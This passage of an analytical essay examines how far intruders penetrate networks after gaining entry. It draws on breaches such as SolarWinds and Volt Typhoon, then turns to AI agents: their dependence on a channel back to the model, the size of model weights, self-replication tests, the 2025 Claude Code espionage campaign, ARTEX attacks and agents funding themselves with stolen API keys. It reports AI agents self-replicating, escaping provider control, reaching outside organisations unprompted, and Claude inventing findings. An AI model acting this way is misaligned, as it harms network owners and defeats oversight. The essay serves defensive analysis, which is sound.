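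The contractor's login got the thieves into Target's network, but it wasn't meant to give access to the tills. They still had to move from the supplier systems to the payment systems, install their program on the tills and get the data out. The Senate staff inferred from the thieves' movement between systems that Target hadn't properly isolated its most sensitive ones. That reasoning is a little circular, because intruders sometimes get through good borders too. The timing is better evidence, since three days is very little time to cross a border meant to protect every card payment in the company.

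Target also had a chance to remove the intruders. A barrier that only raises an alarm adds no distance unless someone responds, and nobody acted on the alarms that Target's monitoring software raised on 30 November and 2 December, before or around the time the data began to leave.

The Salesloft Drift intrusion of August 2025 involved far more organisations but went much less deep. Drift is a chat tool for company websites, and many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores sales records. Each connection relied on a token, a long-lived digital key that lets one program into another without a password or a second proof of identity. Intruders stole the tokens from Drift and used them from 8 to 18 August. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

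Salesloft, which owns Drift, later said that the intruders had been in its account at a code-storage service between March and June. They therefore spent months getting the tokens from one vendor and ten days using them on its customers, at a rate of up to 70 customers a day. Breaking into 700 customers individually would have taken more than 13 years, even at one a week.

The tokens opened only the Salesforce records, however, not the customers' own networks. To go deeper, the intruders searched the records for passwords and keys pasted into support messages, so how far they could get depended on how often each customer had shared secrets this way. Some customers had shared many. Cloudflare, a large internet company, found 104 of its own keys in the stolen data, replaced them all and said it had seen no sign that anybody had used them.

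In at least one case, one extra barrier at the customer's end was enough to stop an attacker. Okta, which sells login services, reported that somebody had tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account, the same shortcut that worked against other customers. The attempt failed because Okta accepted such connections only from a list of approved addresses.

### SolarWinds and the choice of victims

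SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into SolarWinds in September 2019 and hid their own code in Orion updates that customers began to receive in March 2020. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 organisations installed an altered update, but the White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

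Together those are about 0.6 percent of the organisations that installed the update. The intruders didn't try to go deeper in all 18,000, so this low share doesn't show a steep gradient. The hidden code reported which network it was in, and the intruders picked the ones they wanted. In June 2020, six months before anybody discovered the code, they removed it from the updates. They seem to have had enough victims, which would be surprising if most of them had been too hard to exploit.

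Two figures on the SolarWinds intrusions are not easy to reconcile. A CISA official said in January 2021 that about 30 percent of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, so the intruders had other ways in. SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had actually been hacked through Orion.

An attacker's choices can still show that going deeper was difficult or risky, since otherwise she would have had little reason to leave thousands of networks alone. But the number of victims may have deterred her, rather than the depth. Suppose every victim has a 0.5 percent chance of discovering the intrusion, and one discovery exposes the whole operation. With 109 victims, the chance that nobody notices is 58 percent. With 18,000, it is practically zero. A careful spy would stop at a hundred or so even if each network took her five minutes. Huntley and Shives describe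 this perishability, which limits how widely an attacker can use a method more than how deep she can go with it.

Victims that had kept some barriers in place provide better evidence that distance still weakens an attacker's reach. In June 2021, Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that some networks had blocked their Orion servers from connecting out to the internet, and that CISA had seen no further exploitation there. An ordinary firewall rule seems to have stopped the intruders even after the compromised Orion software had given them a way in. This isn't proof, since they might not have chosen those networks anyway.

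The ordinary login barrier beyond the Orion servers also helped end the operation. The intruders had gone undetected on those servers for months before FireEye, a security company among the victims, noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account to pass the identity check.

The amount of effort they spent after the shortcut is unknown. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that his company's engineers thought at least 1,000 people had worked on the operation. Microsoft was itself a victim, so it had a reason to present the attackers as nearly unstoppable, and the figure doesn't separate the work on the update from the work inside each victim. SolarWinds shows at most that the intruders still had to spend some effort after the shortcut. It can't show whether that effort rose with each further barrier, because nobody has published how many barriers they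 met in each network or how often they gave up.

### Volt Typhoon and the meaning of a long stay

In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they say works for the Chinese government, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because the victims held little information that spies would normally want.

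At one water utility, the intruders already had an administrator's login when they connected to the network. Over nine months they moved to a file server, a domain controller and two other servers, the last of which was next to the systems that run the industrial equipment. CISA's red team took over the plant operator's domain controller in about two weeks.

Volt Typhoon's nine months at the water utility show how long the group was willing to take. They set an upper limit on the access distance, which was shorter by an unknown amount. They don't show that the utility was 20 times as hard to cross, because a red team has three months and wants to produce results. Volt Typhoon had no deadline and gained more from staying hidden than from arriving early, so it could move on a quiet day once a month.

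In Boulding's terms, Volt Typhoon built forward bases in peacetime, as the United States did in Europe. Soldiers at a foreign base need food and pay every day, whereas a hidden login costs almost nothing to keep. But the login can stop working overnight if the owner replaces a server or changes a password, and the intruder may not find out until she needs it. A patient attacker therefore covers the distance in advance but risks the owner unknowingly increasing it again.

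### Why failures rarely appear in the record

Most public information about real intrusions concerns successful ones. Organisations usually don't see an intruder blocked at the firewall as notable, and intruders who give up don't report their failures. The public record therefore makes barriers look weaker than they are. Suppose that half of all networks with a certain border can be crossed in two days and the other half in 200, and that attackers give up after 30 days. Every recorded success would have taken two days, while the average for all the networks would be 101 days.

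*Stuxnet, revisited (again)* argues that the exceptional case of Stuxnet has shaped how people think about the strategic relevance of cyber operations in general. An infected drive that carries ordinary malware across an air gap and breaks nothing doesn't become a famous case, so anyone who judges the difficulty of crossing air gaps from Stuxnet alone will probably overestimate it.

Even for Stuxnet, it is hard to say what the cost covers. According to the announcement of a talk he gave at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay now thinks Stuxnet is better understood as part of a series of discreet campaigns over two decades than as a single event. If the same people and tools served several campaigns, dividing the cost among them is guesswork. He also points out that public knowledge of such operations influences how the attackers behave, so published cases may be a poor guide to what they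 will do next.

CISA's tests avoid some of these problems because the team reports its failures. But CISA can publish an account only in coordination with the organisation concerned, and it chooses cases that teach a lesson, so a test in which the team spent three months without getting past the first email might not appear. The tests also cover only three networks, and none of them was compared with an otherwise identical network that had one more or one fewer border.

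A few companies do publish their near misses. Okta explained that its list of approved addresses had stopped the stolen token, and Palo Alto Networks reported in December 2020 that its own security product had blocked an attempt to move beyond one of its SolarWinds servers. Both companies sell security, so these reports are good advertising. A company whose defences held only because the intruder lost interest would have much less reason to report it.

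## AI agents outside test networks

When the plant operator's defenders removed CISA's red team from most of the machines it had compromised, the team still had its people, its tools and everything it had learned. A digital AI actor is an AI agent that itself carries out an operation over a network. Whether or not a person directs it, it can lose more than the red team did, because its home base is the computers that run it, and those often belong to a company that can shut it out.

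### The channel back to the home base

An agent consists of a model and a program around it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and usually needs specialised chips. The program sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model chooses and sends back the result. The program can run on a laptop, but the model usually runs in a data centre.

If such an agent breaks into the soft-drink bottler's network from abroad, it has to send a message out to the model and get an answer back for every decision. Like a human intruder working remotely, it therefore needs an open channel through all the barriers it has passed.

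The channel carries little data. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15 hours. At about four bytes of text per token, that is roughly 290 megabytes, less than many people use to stream a film, so a defender who looks only for large transfers would miss it. But an owner can block a machine from contacting the internet without knowing that an intruder is there. CISA saw no further exploitation in the networks that had blocked their SolarWinds servers this way.

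A channel that passes through more barriers is more likely to fail. Suppose each barrier has a 2 percent chance per day of closing the channel, because an administrator changes a rule, replaces a machine or notices the traffic. A channel through one barrier then has a 75 percent chance of lasting 14 days, and a channel through six has an 18 percent chance. The model remains as capable, but the deeper it goes, the more often it loses contact with the furthest machines it has reached. Speed offsets much of this risk. An agent that needs only 15.4 hours, the median time in Zero Energy, would lose a channel through six barriers about 7.5 percent of the time.

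### How big a copy is

An agent that placed a copy of itself inside the target's network would no longer need the channel to make decisions. The copy would act like Boulding's forward base, but it would not reduce the force at home as sending troops forward does, because the original model would remain in place.

However, the copy first has to be transferred. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. Sending that file takes 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a good office connection, and 9.7 days at 10 megabits per second. The file contains about 3,600 times as much data as the remote agent's messages, so a limit on large transfers could stop a copy while barely affecting a remote agent.

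Few ordinary machines could run it either. An office computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 1.5 percent of the file. The parameters alone would need six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The bottler probably owns no such chips, so a copy of this size could run only at a company that has its own machines for large AI models or rents them.

A model with 30 billion parameters would take 30 gigabytes and cross the slow connection in less than seven hours. Some desktop computers could run it, but smaller models are usually weaker. The attacker must choose between a strong agent that depends on a communication channel and a weaker one that can work alone. This choice matters most at an air gap. A program that could make its own decisions there would need less advance preparation than Stuxnet did, if the plant's computers could run it.

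### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, divides this into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up the copy, and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading models tested in the original study could rent cloud computers and copy parameters out of simple security set-ups. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to keep a copy running reliably. The study concluded that they were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

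The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' ability to self-replicate in simplified tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the success rate on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

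AISI tests the component skills of replication separately, so the 60 percent is also not the chance that an agent would replicate from start to finish. The tests run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors where possible. AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't do the whole, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do all the parts can do the whole. If replication took four stages in a row and an agent passed each 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts. An agent that could retry a failed stage unnoticed would succeed more often, as in the cost model.

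Palisade, a research group, tested the whole process under easier conditions. According to Live in the Future, the agents were explicitly told to replicate, the target machines already had suitable chips, and no system was in place to detect intruders. Palisade calculated from the measured success rates and times that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 could produce 13,000 copies within twelve hours, which it presented as an upper bound, not a forecast.

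The number of copies would have to double about every 53 minutes. If each copy made one attempt per doubling, they would complete the 2,046 attempts that ten barriers take under full eviction in less than ten hours. But sending Mistral Large 4 in 53 minutes requires about 2.7 gigabits per second for each copy. At 10 megabits per second, each doubling would take 9.7 days, so one copy would become only two within 14 days, Mandiant's median time to detection. Exponential growth is much less threatening when each new copy requires a terabyte transfer and a rare machine.

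### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

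Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen logins to go further into a network, and decided what data to take. They therefore controlled the points where the operation crossed a barrier. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, which involved a database, the agents worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

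At the first example's rates, a person who only reviewed and approved could supervise 24 to 30 targets at once. That is roughly all the targets in the campaign, although Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part, and somebody also had to build the system that coordinated the agents. If approval takes ten minutes per barrier, six barriers take an hour of a person's time, so the human time needed still rises with the number of barriers, but very slowly.

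Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This work probably grows as attackers move deeper into a network, since each new login is another claim to check.

The attackers had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work before it would help. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it went on for so long, and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The bans cut off the agents, but there was evidence that the attackers had already given other teams lasting access. The bans also did not revoke the logins the agents had stolen, so the victims still had to evict the intruders themselves.

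Unlike a breach investigator, the company that runs an attacker's model can see the attacks that fail. Anthropic's record therefore includes the targets that were not breached, perhaps 25 of the 30. A list of what stopped each attempt would be some of the best evidence available on access distance, but Anthropic published only the totals. It also named no victims and could observe only the attackers' use of Claude. Anthropic sells Claude for cyber defence and urged security teams to use AI, so its conclusions suit its commercial interests.

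### ARTEX

In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. Its stated purpose was authorised testing, but criminals and state-sponsored groups soon used it too. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other fields. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

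The FBI doesn't report how many barriers the agents passed in those three hours, and the figure describes only some intrusions, presumably the fastest. An agent that finds an administrator's password on a public website has crossed almost no distance, however fast it works. The FBI does mention that security software blocked some attempts to move on to domain controllers. This is one of the few signs in the public record of a barrier inside a network stopping an AI agent.

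The attackers also used trust links. The FBI wrote that a compromise involving ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this number refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. One supplier gave the attackers many targets, as the stolen Drift tokens did at more than 700 companies, but nobody has published how many of the attempts succeeded.

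The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives a higher count of successes, though only second-hand. It reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found that a Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or about 13 a day. It doesn't define a breach or give the number of targets the group tried, so the figure is better evidence of the agents' speed than of how far they got into each target.

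An AI-run campaign also hit the European Commission, as its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. It took several applications offline as a precaution and later restored most of them. Regnier said that the Commission had contained much of the attack and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. He didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that it was ARTEX. Taking the applications offline cut off the agents' access, but it also disrupted the Commission's own services for a while, a burden the attacker did not share.

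Evidence about other recent cases is thinner. In November 2026, an attack led the British government to take down online welfare and pension services. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, didn't say whether agents had carried out the attack or had only assisted people (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Agents also crossed borders without hostile operators in 2026. Some that were being tested reached or tried to reach outside organisations on their own initiative. AISI said that the attempts in its own tests failed and caused no harm that it could find.

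### Agents that pay their way with stolen keys

ARTEX relies on models that others provide rather than its own, so its home base is divided between the attacker's computer and the model provider's data centre. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which had no visible safeguards against this use.

Amazon's decoys revealed that some attackers kept the models running with stolen keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that ran from 3 October until Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. The agents stole keys that give programs access to paid AI models, and the attackers used those keys to run more agents that stole more keys, much as an army lives off the country it marches through. Owners can revoke their stolen keys, but the attackers can replace them with keys from other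 victims, so the operation doesn't depend on any one victim.

The arrangement also exposed the attackers. Amazon learned about the campaign because the agents sent decoy AI services requests that contained records of their own operations. Amazon warned that not every target in the records had necessarily suffered a breach. Agents that invent successes, as Claude did in 2025, will include them in their records.

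On another Amazon decoy, an agent carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that Amazon judged with moderate confidence that no person was guiding it. The agent tried five ways of taking the fake data out, changing its method after each failure. It apparently didn't recognise that the whole network was fake. The time measures how fast an agent works on a network deliberately made easy to enter.

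### Cheap barriers or a base that others control

These cases may show that agents make each barrier easier to cross. The NCSC reported in November that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that agents were faster than human attackers without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned at once from their failures and cost little to run at scale. Agents could now find in minutes the forgotten keys that had gone unnoticed for years. They shorten access distance by finding shortcuts that already existed, which fits the range results, where nobody had planted a route into Zero Energy.

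However, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The agents in its cases mostly got past barriers that were missing or broken. Agents may also get past sound barriers, but the real intrusions reported so far are poor evidence that they can. Even so, their low price lets an attacker search more companies. If searching one company costs $100 with a person and $2 with an agent, an attacker with $10,000 can search 5,000 companies instead of 100. She can then reach many more targets behind few barriers, though targets behind many barriers are no easier to reach.

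The second reading is that agents still depend on computing power, accounts and channels that others can withdraw. This argument is weakest for accounts and computing power. Anthropic took ten days to ban the accounts it found, while some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access in less than three hours. Attackers can also run open-weight models on rented machines, buy access from illegal resellers or steal keys. ARTEX's developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet, including any run by legitimate users.

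The channel is different because one end of it is in the target's network. The bottler can block its plant computers from contacting the internet, whatever model the attacker uses and whoever pays for it. The bottler will lose some convenience, as it did when it had no remote repairs, and it has to set up the block before an attack if an intrusion takes only three hours. A copy of the model inside the network would get around the block, but today's largest models are too big for most of the places an attacker would want to put them.

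Owners can also slow an agent down. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists limits on how many requests each account can make, as well as false logins and other tripwires that use up an agent's time. At one action every eight seconds, 2,046 attempts take about four and a half hours, but a limit of ten an hour would stretch that to eight and a half days. The limit works only if the agent can't open hundreds of accounts, so the NCSC also advises owners to restrict new sign-ups.

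If an agent finds ten logins, nine of them decoys, and tries them in random order, it has a 90 percent chance of setting off an alarm before it reaches the real one. An experienced intruder might recognise some of the decoys, but the agents in Liu and colleagues' networks triggered them repeatedly. For now, agents' noise also helps defenders, and the NCSC considers current tools easy to detect. It warned that this may change if developers start designing them for stealth.
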